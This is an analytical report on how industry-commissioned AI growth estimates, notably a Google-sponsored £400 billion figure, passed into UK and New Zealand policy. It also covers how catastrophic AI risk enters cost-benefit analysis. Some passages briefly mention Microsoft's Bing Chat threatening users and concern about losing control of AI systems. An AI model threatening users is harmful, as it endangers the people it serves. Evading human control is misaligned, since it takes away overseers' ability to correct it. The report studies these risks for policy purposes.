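The toll bridge was worth £4 million a year to the town. Suppose it also has a 1 per cent chance each year of collapsing and causing £600 million in deaths and damage. The town gains £4 million in 99 years out of 100, so this is the most likely result and the natural central estimate. But the average loss from collapses is £6 million a year (1% × £600 million), so the bridge costs the town £2 million a year on average. A study that reported £4 million would be correct about a typical year but would mislead the council about whether to build.

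Experience would be slow to correct the mistake, because the bridge has a 90 per cent chance of standing for its first ten years, and each year without a collapse would look like evidence that the engineers had worried too much.

A range of estimates helps in assessing a severe risk only if it includes the disaster. DSIT's slow, medium and rapid scenarios differ in how many firms adopt AI, and BCG's lowest and highest scenarios differ in how much those firms gain. Neither range includes a disaster, just as a forecast that bridge tolls will bring in £3 million to £5 million, depending on traffic, leaves out the possibility that the bridge collapses.

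One alternative is scenario analysis. Analysts describe several possible futures and work out what each would mean, without claiming to know how likely each one is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses four OECD scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. The report is the second edition of a scientific review that governments set up after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park.

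Another is break-even analysis, a way to calculate how likely a disaster would have to be for a project to stop being worthwhile. For the bridge, the break-even probability is 0.67 per cent a year (£4 million ÷ £600 million), or one in 150. The council's engineers may not know exactly how likely a collapse is, but they may well be confident that it is much less likely than that.

The same calculation can be applied to AI, using DSIT's estimated gain of £117 billion in 2030 and the £2 million per life assumed earlier for road deaths. An AI-related disaster that killed 100,000 people in Britain would cost £200 billion, so it would cancel the gain only if its chance of happening that year were above 58 per cent. One that killed everyone in the country, about 69 million people, would cost £138 trillion, so a chance of about one in 1,200 would be enough to cancel the gain. Whether severe risks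 can overturn an economic case therefore depends heavily on how severe they are.

Sponsors have a reasonable defence here, although I haven't seen them make it.

The chance of such a disaster depends mainly on how a few developers build and release their systems. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). If British solicitors stopped using AI tomorrow, the risk would hardly change, so a study of British adoption can leave it out, just as it leaves out anything else that would happen anyway. This justification fails when the sponsor uses the study to argue for lighter regulation of developers, because regulation could change the risk.

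### Charles Jones's models of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) weighed AI's economic benefits against the risk of human extinction in one calculation. In his simplest model, he assumed that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, and that each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. He also assumed that society could stop using it at any time and keep the gains.

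To compare the two, Jones needed a price for a year of life. American estimates put it at around $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. Society should keep using AI as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) ≤ growth rate

If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the left side is 6 per cent, which is less than 10, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 per cent, and society should never start.

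At a risk of 1 per cent, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. That happens eventually because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon it happens depends on a number that economists call γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With today's consumption, c, set to 1, the value of a year of life is:

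- 6 + ln(c) if γ is 1
- 7c − 1 if γ is 2

The first expression reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. The second reaches 10 when people are 57 per cent richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent chance. Both use the same growth rate and yearly risk, and differ only in the assumption about how much people enjoy being rich.

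In a second model, Jones compared AI with ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and treated the risk of extinction as a single gamble at the start. He then calculated the highest risk worth accepting, a break-even value like the one in 150 for the bridge. He also modelled an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite, and versions in which AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

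| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling however much people consume, so even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, while longer lives justify far more. This suggests that a large GDP figure in a sponsored study is a poor argument for accepting a risk of catastrophe. AI's contribution to medicine, which GDP mostly misses, would be a stronger argument.

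Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent used in his models "completely made up" and says the models are meant to show which assumptions matter. The models also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people would consider extinction worse. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves them.

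The models also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. An online response that borrows the paper's title, ‘The AI Dilemma’, adds that option. Its author corrected a coding error in August 2025 and found that some delay was best in certain cases.

### How much would it be worth spending on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took AI's development as given and asked how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

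How much to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his main case, Jones assumed a 1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years and gave no weight to future generations. He also assumed that unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and that spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

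That is an enormous sum for a reduction of a third of a percentage point. Jones tested how much it depended on his inputs by running 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in about a third, usually because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

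In Jones's equations, with the other inputs from the main case unchanged, spending on safety becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk of extinction exceeds about 0.24 per cent, or one in 420. In a survey he cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of the risk of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, but they would have to be at least 20 times too high to reverse the conclusion that the spending is worthwhile. That assumes the spending reduces the risk as much as Jones supposes, and nobody has good evidence on whether it would.

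Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general, without appealing to the interests of people who might live thousands of years from now.

### How much evidence should governments require?

Some researchers reject this kind of calculation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI "is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to delay new rules until researchers understand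 what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

There are good reasons to wait for more evidence. A strict rule based on a mistaken fear can delay useful products for years, and people can justify almost any restriction by imagining a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, also warn that acting too early can lead to ineffective or even harmful measures. But they add that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed, and they call this tradeoff the "evidence dilemma".

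*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also difficult to measure, and there are no data on harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to disregard warnings.

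Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because they chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. A fair test would also include warnings that turned out to be wrong.

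Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering powerful models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025 and the UK had one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

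Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring registration "practically negligible", but they don't estimate the cost of all 15 measures. This is the same omission as counting AI's productivity gains without counting the cost of adopting AI. They do note that the largest developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments.

The two sides disagree less than their dispute suggests. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise at length, ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. Five of the seventeen had industry ties that their article did not disclose. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all later helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

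Whatever standard a government chooses for assessing risks, it should apply to benefits as well. Public First's figure of £550 billion for 2035 is a forecast about a technology that keeps changing, and nobody can check it against results yet. Growth forecasters have some advantage because they can study how electricity, the PC and the internet spread, whereas there are no previous human extinctions to study. That justifies wider uncertainty about catastrophe, but not leaving the risk out of a calculation, which amounts to setting it to zero.

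### Who decides what an assessment covers?

The US Congress once had an office that studied the benefits and harms of a technology together. In the 1960s, legislators worried that they depended on interested parties for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for early indications of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technologies. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions.

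The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) process made it difficult for one interest to control a study's scope. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, sometimes on behalf of the minority party. Staff checked whether interest in the study was broad and bipartisan, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to proceed. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, each major study also had an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome, who could suggest different approaches and criticise drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views and did not ask the panel to agree. OTA remained responsible for the conclusions, and the board reviewed each major study before release.

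Each study took one to two years, and critics said Congress often needed answers sooner. Others accused OTA of bias, of serving a narrow group in Congress and of duplicating other agencies' work. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, during a drive to shrink the government, and the office closed that September. In its 23 years it produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings. The Government Accountability Office, which later took on some of this work, completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

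Germany's parliament has had a similar office since 1990, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs under contract. Parliamentary groups and committees propose topics, and the research committee chooses among them. As with OTA, the people who will use the study choose the question, and companies that sell the technology can contribute evidence but don't commission the work.

Environmental impact assessment is closer to the sponsored AI studies, because the developer of a project usually pays for the report. Under EU law, a company that wants to build a large power station must describe the station's likely environmental effects, and it typically hires consultants to do so. It can first ask the public authority which effects to cover, a step called scoping, and the report must follow any opinion the authority gives. Since a 2014 revision, the law has also required developers to consider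 how vulnerable the project is to major accidents and disasters. The company therefore doesn't have the final say on the study's scope, and it can't leave out disasters just because they are unlikely.

Scoping can still go wrong, especially when many small effects add up. Suppose ten data centres each plan to take 3 per cent of a river's summer flow. If each developer's consultants treat 3 per cent as too little to study, all ten reports could omit water, although together the data centres would take 30 per cent of the flow. Similarly, an AI risk that is negligible for one firm's use of a chatbot may be serious for the technology as a whole.

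### Should benefits and risks be in separate reports?

Public First's study for Microsoft estimates the benefits of AI and the International AI Safety Report covers the risks, with almost no overlap. In the report, Bengio and colleagues discuss eight kinds of risk, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to loss of control over AI systems, but have no chapter on benefits. They acknowledge in their summary that AI is already useful in healthcare, science and education, but don't estimate how much that is worth.

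The safety report has much broader oversight. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Companies including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, while concern about loss of control rests partly on laboratory studies and theory. They judged that the systems available at the time could not yet pose that risk.

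Reports about risks also have to leave some out. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, partly because a new United Nations panel would cover broader concerns. They explain the change, but someone who reads only the 2026 edition will learn little about the harms that AI's critics raise most often in planning disputes and copyright cases.

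The UN panel covered both the benefits and the risks of AI in a document published in July 2026. The 40-member panel, co-chaired by Bengio, reports that AI has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. It also warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. But the panel doesn't assess in its summary whether the benefits of faster development outweigh the risks, and its mandate rules out prescribing policy.

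It makes sense for different experts to study economic benefits and severe risks. An economist who can model adoption by small firms probably can't judge whether a language model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one team trying to do everything might do it all badly. But a minister then receives an estimate of £550 billion from one group and a warning that is "uncertain but could be severe" from another. Only the estimate is easy to put in a speech, and there is no simple way to subtract the warning from it.

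In Britain, the same department, DSIT, handles evidence on both AI's economic benefits and its risks. It produced the government's estimate of AI's economic gain, and its AI Security Institute provides the safety report's secretariat. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who answered the parliamentary question about Google's £400 billion, also wrote a foreword to the safety report. Under the Green Book, officials proposing to spend public money on AI would have to consider costs, benefits and risks together, but a minister can quote a growth figure in a speech or strategy without doing so.

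## How did a Google-commissioned figure become a UK government figure?

The £400 billion figure entered government use through the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, led the plan at ministers' request and took the figure from Public First's 2023 report for Google. Government bodies then cited the plan, and at least one trade publication credited the estimate to the government. In January 2026 the government published a much lower estimate of its own, but one of its agencies repeated the £400 billion figure the same day. The minister for AI named Google as the sponsor that October, after an opposition MP asked what evidence supported the figure.

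### What Google and the press wrote in 2023

Public First's 2023 report describes the source of the £400 billion gain in three ways. It is generative AI tools in the executive summary, "AI" in the chapter on AI's importance to the economy, and "AI-powered innovation" in Google's foreword. The model covered only the time that generative AI could save on work tasks. Someone who read only the foreword might reasonably have thought the figure also included driverless cars and new medicines.

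When Google announced the report in July 2023, it wrote that AI could create the £400 billion "under the right conditions". It didn't list the conditions, but it said that government, business and charities would have to work together.

Journalists mentioned a limitation of the estimate that Google's announcement left out. Williams (2023), in *AI tech shift is ‘most profound’ seen in our lifetimes*, wrote that the estimate "does not take account of the impact on some jobs and businesses". Bdaily's report made the same point, so both may have taken it from the news agency PA, which had interviewed Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein. She told PA that AI would destroy some jobs and create "a whole new set" of others. Newspaper readers in July 2023 could therefore learn who was behind the figure and one important thing it left out, but later government press releases often included neither detail.

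### From Google's policy paper to the Action Plan

Google took the figure to policymakers in 2024 in its policy paper *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which shares its title with Public First's study for Microsoft. Google wrote that the 2023 report had "found" that AI-powered innovation could create over £400 billion, although "estimated" would have been more accurate. According to ITPro's *Google says UK needs policy step change to embrace its AI potential*, Weinstein said the benefits "will not come automatically" and would require "a comprehensive AI opportunity agenda".

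The vague condition of 2023 had become a request to the government, which Google made openly. A forecast can reasonably depend on policy, but none of the six steps Public First published has an input for government policy, so nobody can use them to calculate how much of the £400 billion the country would lose without Google's agenda.

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, soon commissioned Clifford to write a plan for AI. At the time, Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the government. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Clifford wrote, says in a section on what stops private firms from adopting AI that adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030".

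Public First had written that generative AI tools could create "over £400 billion in value". Clifford replaced generative AI with AI adoption in general and value with economic growth, and dropped "over". Most importantly, he added the word "additional", which implies that the £400 billion would come on top of the growth Britain could expect anyway. Public First never said so clearly, and on one reading of its growth rate, only about £130 billion would be additional.

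In a footnote, Clifford names Public First and the title *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, but he dates the report to 2024 and doesn't mention that Google paid for it. The title strongly hints at Google's involvement, though a study by one of Google's critics could have the same title. The footnote links to a summary page where Public First gives the figure as "over £400bn in value".

The word "could" was the only qualification from 2023 that clearly remained. Clifford's next sentence, about the benefits of "safe, effective and swift" adoption, nearly states a condition, but he didn't mention the jobs and businesses that the estimate leaves out.

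Even so, the £400 billion figure has a better source than some of the plan's other numbers. Clifford's only source for the claim that AI assistants can free up to 20 per cent of an employee's time is "Business leader interviews, August 2024", which readers can't look up.

The UK government's website labels the plan an independent report, but Kyle wrote the foreword and presented the plan to Parliament as a command paper, a type of document ministers usually use to set out policy. This made it easy to mistake Clifford's figures for the government's.

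In its press release launching the plan, the UK government cited a different figure, an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it. The government said this could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average. That is 1.5 per cent of an economy of about £3.1 trillion, so it is probably the amount AI would add each year on top of the previous years' gains. Six such additions would make the economy about £280 billion larger by 2030. Even this generous forecast is well below the plan's £400 billion.

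### How a gain became a "skills gap"

In his April 2025 summary of *AI Works*, a training report by Google and Public First, Stanton wrote that the UK "stands to gain" up to £400 billion, which sounds more certain than "could". In *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle*, its announcement of the report, Google made several requests to the government, including that its Industrial Strategy should support AI adoption, "as outlined in the AI Opportunities Action Plan".

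Clifford had used Google's figure to introduce that recommendation, and Google was now citing Clifford's plan to support the same recommendation. A minister who read both documents might think two independent sources agreed.

Google also asked the government to guarantee AI training and tools for every public sector worker. That would create a large market for companies like Google. About six million people work in the British public sector, and licences for all of them would cost £1.8 billion a year at the £300 per person assumed earlier for the solicitors' software.

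The figure changed most in October 2025. Skills England, the government agency for skills training in England, published a report on AI skills by Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London. The UK government's press release, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, attributes the estimate, now "up to £400 billion", to the Action Plan. Google appears in it only as a partner, with a quotation from its public policy director, Katie O'Donovan, welcoming the agency's work.

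The report itself, Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), is clearer about the source. The version updated on 4 November cites both the Action Plan and *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*. It also includes the words "up to", which are in neither the Action Plan nor the 2023 report. They may have come from *AI Works*, or somebody may have added them out of caution.

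The bigger problem is the term "skills gap". The £400 billion was an estimate of everything Britain could gain from AI, so calling it a skills gap implies that the country would lose all of it without training. Google and Public First had themselves written that at most half of the gain, or £200 billion, depended on workers adopting AI. Many workers will also learn to use AI without government help. If those workers produced £150 billion of the £200 billion, the skills gap would be worth £50 billion.

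The amount in the headline didn't come from Ameen's research either. She held six workshops and a roundtable and reviewed existing studies to find out which skills each industry lacked and why. She warns that the workshops were not statistically representative. Her findings, such as poor digital skills in construction and a shortage of training for freelancers in the creative industries, are useful without a monetary estimate.

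Trade publications took the change further. The headline of Workplace Journal's *Businesses face £400bn growth loss without urgent AI skills boost* (2025) described the gap as a loss, although the growth had not happened yet. National Technology News' *New government measures address ‘major AI skills gap’* also changed the source, reporting that the government had "previously estimated" the £400 billion. The mistake is understandable because the press release attributes the figure to a plan the government had published and mentions Google only as a supporter of the training.

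### Three figures on one day

On 28 January 2026 the government expanded AI Skills Boost, its programme of free AI courses, with a new target of 10 million workers. To accompany the launch, DSIT published its estimate that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030.

The UK government's press release, *Free AI training for all*, used only the top of that range, saying that more AI adoption could unlock "up to £140 billion in annual economic output". That figure comes from DSIT's rapid scenario, in which 60 per cent of firms use AI by 2034. The quoted sentence omits both this assumption and the £55 billion at the bottom of the range.

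The same press release quotes companies and organisations that support the programme. Maureen Costello of Google Cloud said that AI training was "key to unlocking a productivity boost worth over £400 billion". Sue Duke of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, also gave a figure of more than £400 billion, but called it a gain in "productive capacity". Public First doesn't use that phrase for its estimate, so she may have been referring to another study.

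The highest figure in that day's announcements was more than seven times the lowest. Companies can quote whichever forecast they like, but Skills England is part of the government. Its chair, Phil Smith, wrote on its blog that day that the lack of skills was holding the country back from "AI's potential to add £400 billion to the economy by 2030". He gave no source or caveat. Skills England had used the same number three months earlier, so whoever drafted the post probably reused it without checking whether the government had anything newer.

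These figures are for AI in general, but the announcement was about training. DSIT's estimate for the training itself was £7.5 billion a year. The £140 billion in the press release is nearly 19 times that amount, and the £400 billion in Smith's post is 53 times. Readers needed the £7.5 billion estimate to judge whether the courses were worth running, but Smith's post does not mention it.

### The minister's answer in October 2026

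Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on AI, asked the government on 9 October 2026 for the evidence behind the figure in the Action Plan. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 26 October that the figure came from a 2023 report "commissioned by Google and produced by Public First", according to the UK Parliament website.

Narayan then gave DSIT's range, which he called "hugely uncertain", and a central estimate of £120 billion. This appears to be the £117 billion from DSIT's medium scenario, rounded up. The £120 billion estimate is 30 per cent of the older figure, or about £1,700 per person in the UK instead of £5,800.

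Even in this answer, Narayan described the gain slightly differently, attributing it to "AI adoption and data investment". DSIT's five equations contain no separate term for investment in data.

His description of the older estimate, on the other hand, was almost identical to Public First's original wording. In the three years between them, writers had changed both what the figure meant and where it came from:

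| Date | Writer | Amount | Description | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Public First | Over £400bn | Value that generative AI tools could create by 2030 | Its own model |
| January 2025 | Clifford, in the Action Plan | £400bn | Additional growth from AI adoption by 2030 | Public First |
| April 2025 | Stanton | Up to £400bn | Annual economic growth from AI | Google and Public First |
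| October 2025 | UK government press release | Up to £400bn | Gain from AI adoption by 2030, called a "skills gap" in the headline | Action Plan |
| October 2025 | National Technology News | Up to £400bn | Gain from AI adoption by 2030 | The government |
| January 2026 | Smith, on Skills England's blog | £400bn | AI's potential to add to the economy by 2030 | None |
| October 2026 | Narayan, to UK Parliament | Over £400bn | Value that generative AI tools could create by 2030 | Google and Public First |

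*UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) points out that Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure. He described the government's assessment as "more recent", which suggests that he prefers it, but he didn't explain why it was so much lower or ask departments to stop using the old figure.

A minister can tell officials which number to use in government documents. Without such an instruction, another agency could still quote the older £400 billion estimate and cite the Action Plan for it. The case for leaving that estimate alone is that the government can't retract it, because it belongs to Public First, and that it could turn out to be closer to the truth than DSIT's if AI improves quickly.

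Google and Public First are responsible for only part of this history. They disclosed in 2023 that Google had commissioned the report, and anyone who followed Clifford's footnote could have found that disclosure within minutes. Neither company wrote the "skills gap" headline. But Google kept promoting the figure to the government and the public for years, and by January 2026 its spokeswoman was using it without the conditions Google had originally attached.

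### Which decisions rested on the figure?

Officials clearly used the figure to justify policies. Showing that it influenced those policies is much harder, because that requires knowing what the government would have done without it. Internal drafts or business cases could show that officials changed a decision because of the £400 billion figure, but the published documents mostly show where they cited it.

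In the Action Plan, the figure introduces the three recommendations it most directly supports. Clifford proposed that the government use its new Industrial Strategy to support AI adoption, appoint "AI Sector Champions" in important industries, and work with trade bodies to spread AI across the country, especially among small firms.

Clifford argues for the plan as a whole without using the Google-commissioned figure. In his opening chapter, he writes that investing too little in AI seems much riskier than investing too much. He also justifies some of his most ambitious proposals on other grounds. He wanted at least 20 times as much capacity for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to powerful public computers, because he expected AI to need far more computing power. He proposed special zones for data centres because countries were competing for private investment.

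The later history of the sector champions suggests that the exact figure wasn't decisive for them either. The government appointed eight champions, who wrote adoption plans for their industries. When it responded in June 2026, it justified the work with DSIT's range instead of the £400 billion, and announced schemes worth more than £200 million. The policy continued even though the expected gain had fallen by about 70 per cent. This is only weak evidence about the original decision, because governments rarely cancel a running programme just because a forecast has changed.

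The prime minister announced the AI Skills Boost training programme in June 2025, four months before Skills England's "£400bn AI skills gap" headline, so the headline can't have caused the decision. The same figure in the Action Plan might have contributed to it, but by October Skills England was promoting a policy the government had already chosen.

The government's policies resemble some of Google's requests, but that doesn't prove Google influenced them. In 2023, Google asked for a "UK Research Cloud" to give researchers more computing power, and Clifford later recommended a large expansion of public computing. But the AI Research Resource already existed when he wrote the plan. He also wanted it to use several hardware suppliers so that the government wouldn't depend on one, which doesn't obviously favour Google.

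If Google did shape the plan, it had more direct ways to do so than a number in a footnote. Kyle promised in his foreword to work closely with the world's leading AI companies, and Clifford's evidence included interviews with business leaders. Google is one of the companies providing courses for AI Skills Boost. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, visited a training session at Google's London headquarters two days before the programme's expansion. Such contact is normal when a government wants companies to provide free training, but it makes the effect of any single figure very hard to isolate.

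Whether the figure could have changed a decision depends on how much of AI's gain a policy causes. Suppose the £200 million package of June 2026 produces 1 per cent of the total gain in 2030. That is worth £4 billion if the total is £400 billion and £550 million if it is £55 billion, so the package pays for itself in a single year either way. If the package produces only 0.1 per cent of the gain, it is worth £400 million with Google's figure, £120 million with the government's central estimate and £55 million with its lowest one, so it covers its cost in that year only with Google's figure. Officials therefore need to know how much of the gain their policy would cause, and none of the documents that repeat the £400 billion figure includes an estimate of this.

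## Do such figures travel in the same way elsewhere?

Such figures often travel in the same way elsewhere. An estimate by Microsoft and Accenture took under eleven months to reach New Zealand's national AI strategy, and its weaker scenarios were dropped along the way. British ministers promoted their own savings estimate while the full method remained unpublished. Warnings about lost jobs and the cost of regulation have spread in much the same way.

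### New Zealand's NZ$76 billion

Microsoft and Accenture used the same task-based formula as Public First. Accenture sorted more than 19,000 tasks in 400 occupations by whether they need human contact, whether they are non-routine or poorly defined, and whether law, ethics or custom requires a person to do them. It concluded that generative AI could automate 14 per cent of tasks and help people with another 24 per cent. It also projected that by 2038 the average worker would save 275 hours a year and be 15.5 per cent more productive.

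If 275 hours is 15.5 per cent of the working year, the average person works about 1,775 hours. To save 275 hours on 38 per cent of the work, AI has to cut the time those tasks take by 41 per cent, and practically everyone has to use it. That is close to the 40 per cent saving in an experiment Accenture cites, in which people used ChatGPT for professional writing. Exposed tasks in nursing and dairy farming would therefore have to speed up about as much, on average, as writing did.

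Accenture was more cautious about automation. It describes automating a task as removing the need for workers to do it. By that definition, automating 14 per cent of their work would save about 250 hours a year, but Accenture counted only about 140.

It also modelled where displaced workers might go, which Public First did not do for Google or Microsoft. Accenture estimated how likely people were to move between each pair of jobs, based on the skills the jobs require, and simulated the moves in three scenarios:

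| | Conservative | Central | Upside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to full adoption | 5 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| How firms use AI | Automation only | Automation and helping workers | Automation and helping workers |
| Displaced workers | Can't adapt their skills, and some stay unemployed | All find work, some of it worse | All find work, with better jobs favoured |
| Extra GDP in 2038 | NZ$39 billion | NZ$76 billion | NZ$102 billion |

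The lowest estimate assumes the fastest adoption. Accenture warned that rushing to cut costs through automation would limit the gains, and recommended a more moderate pace.

Unemployment's share of the NZ$37 billion gap between the conservative and central scenarios is hard to isolate, because the scenarios also differ in adoption speed and in how AI is used. Automation provides about half of the 275 hours, and half of NZ$76 billion is NZ$38 billion, so leaving out the help that AI gives workers could explain nearly the whole gap. If so, either unemployment costs very little in the model or faster adoption offsets most of its cost.

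Microsoft introduced an error when it announced the study. In the headline of its press release, it says that generative AI could "more than double New Zealand's productivity". In Accenture's central scenario, the annual growth rate of productivity roughly doubles, from 0.9 to 1.9 per cent, and productivity itself ends up 15.5 per cent higher. The bullet points at the top of the release include the NZ$76 billion and NZ$102 billion figures, but not the NZ$39 billion one.

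### How the figure reached New Zealand's AI strategy

In an April 2025 draft, the New Zealand Government wrote that "industry research" suggested a gain of NZ$76 billion, and added that the Treasury and the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER) had also found that AI could have a significant effect. In a later draft, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) included a panel of estimates that named Accenture and Microsoft. MBIE put their estimate beside one from NZIER and the telecoms company Spark that a 20 per cent increase in the use of advanced digital technologies could raise GDP by 1.15 to 2.08 per cent a year.

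In June 2025 ministers received *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the paper seeking their approval for the strategy. It names Accenture and Microsoft but gives their estimate as "up to $75 billion". That figure is NZ$1 billion too low, and "up to" presents the central scenario as a maximum. The paper doesn't mention that the estimate could be half as large if displaced workers fail to adapt.

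The Privacy Commissioner did warn ministers, in a comment included in the same paper. He supported the aim of using AI but wrote that the strategy, while covering the potential benefits well, missed "the chance to fully consider risks, concerns, and barriers to uptake". He had not yet seen any analysis of where existing regulations worked and where gaps in them worried the public.

The published version, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), returned to the phrase "industry research suggests". It cites Microsoft in brackets and links to the study in its reference list, so readers can find the source but have to look up what "industry" means. It omits Accenture's name and the earlier sentence about the Treasury and NZIER, which would at least have told readers that other estimates existed.

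MBIE's one-page summary shortens the claim further, to "AI could add $76 billion to GDP by 2038." It gives no source and drops the word "generative". Shane Reti, the minister who launched the strategy, used almost the same words, according to Inside Government's *Government launches NZ’s first AI strategy*. The news service MLex then credited the gain to the policy itself. Its article *AI could add over $45 billion to New Zealand economy by 2038* (2025) reported that Reti had said "the initiative" could add NZ$76 billion.

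The missing scenarios matter more here than a missing footnote, because the strategy is mainly meant to get firms to adopt AI. Accenture's results suggest that how firms use AI, and what happens to their staff, could matter more than how soon they start. MBIE's chapter on skills is mostly about teaching people to use and build AI. The Cabinet paper says MBIE will also monitor workforce trends with employers and unions. Monitoring is sensible, but it won't help workers find new jobs.

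However, the estimate can't have caused the government's basic approach to AI. Cabinet agreed in June 2024, two months before Microsoft published the study, to rely on existing laws and guidance in preference to separate AI laws.

Microsoft's own descriptions changed as well. According to Wright (2025), in *Apps and data centres key to local AI success*, Microsoft published a study in June 2025 in which the consultancy Mandala repeated the NZ$39 billion figure and explained that it could result from poor "worker reallocation". But Sorenson, Microsoft's New Zealand head, introduced that study in *Unlocking New Zealand’s $3.4 billion AI advantage* by writing that the earlier research had found a gain of NZ$76 billion to NZ$108 billion. The minimum in this range was the earlier central estimate, and the maximum was NZ$6 billion higher than before.

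In April 2026, Microsoft's regional president, Livesey, wrote in *Charting Aotearoa's digital horizon* that "independent modelling" suggested a gain of up to NZ$102 billion a year by 2038. Livesey didn't name the source, but the amount and year match the upside scenario in Microsoft's joint study with Accenture. If that study is the source, the modelling wasn't independent.

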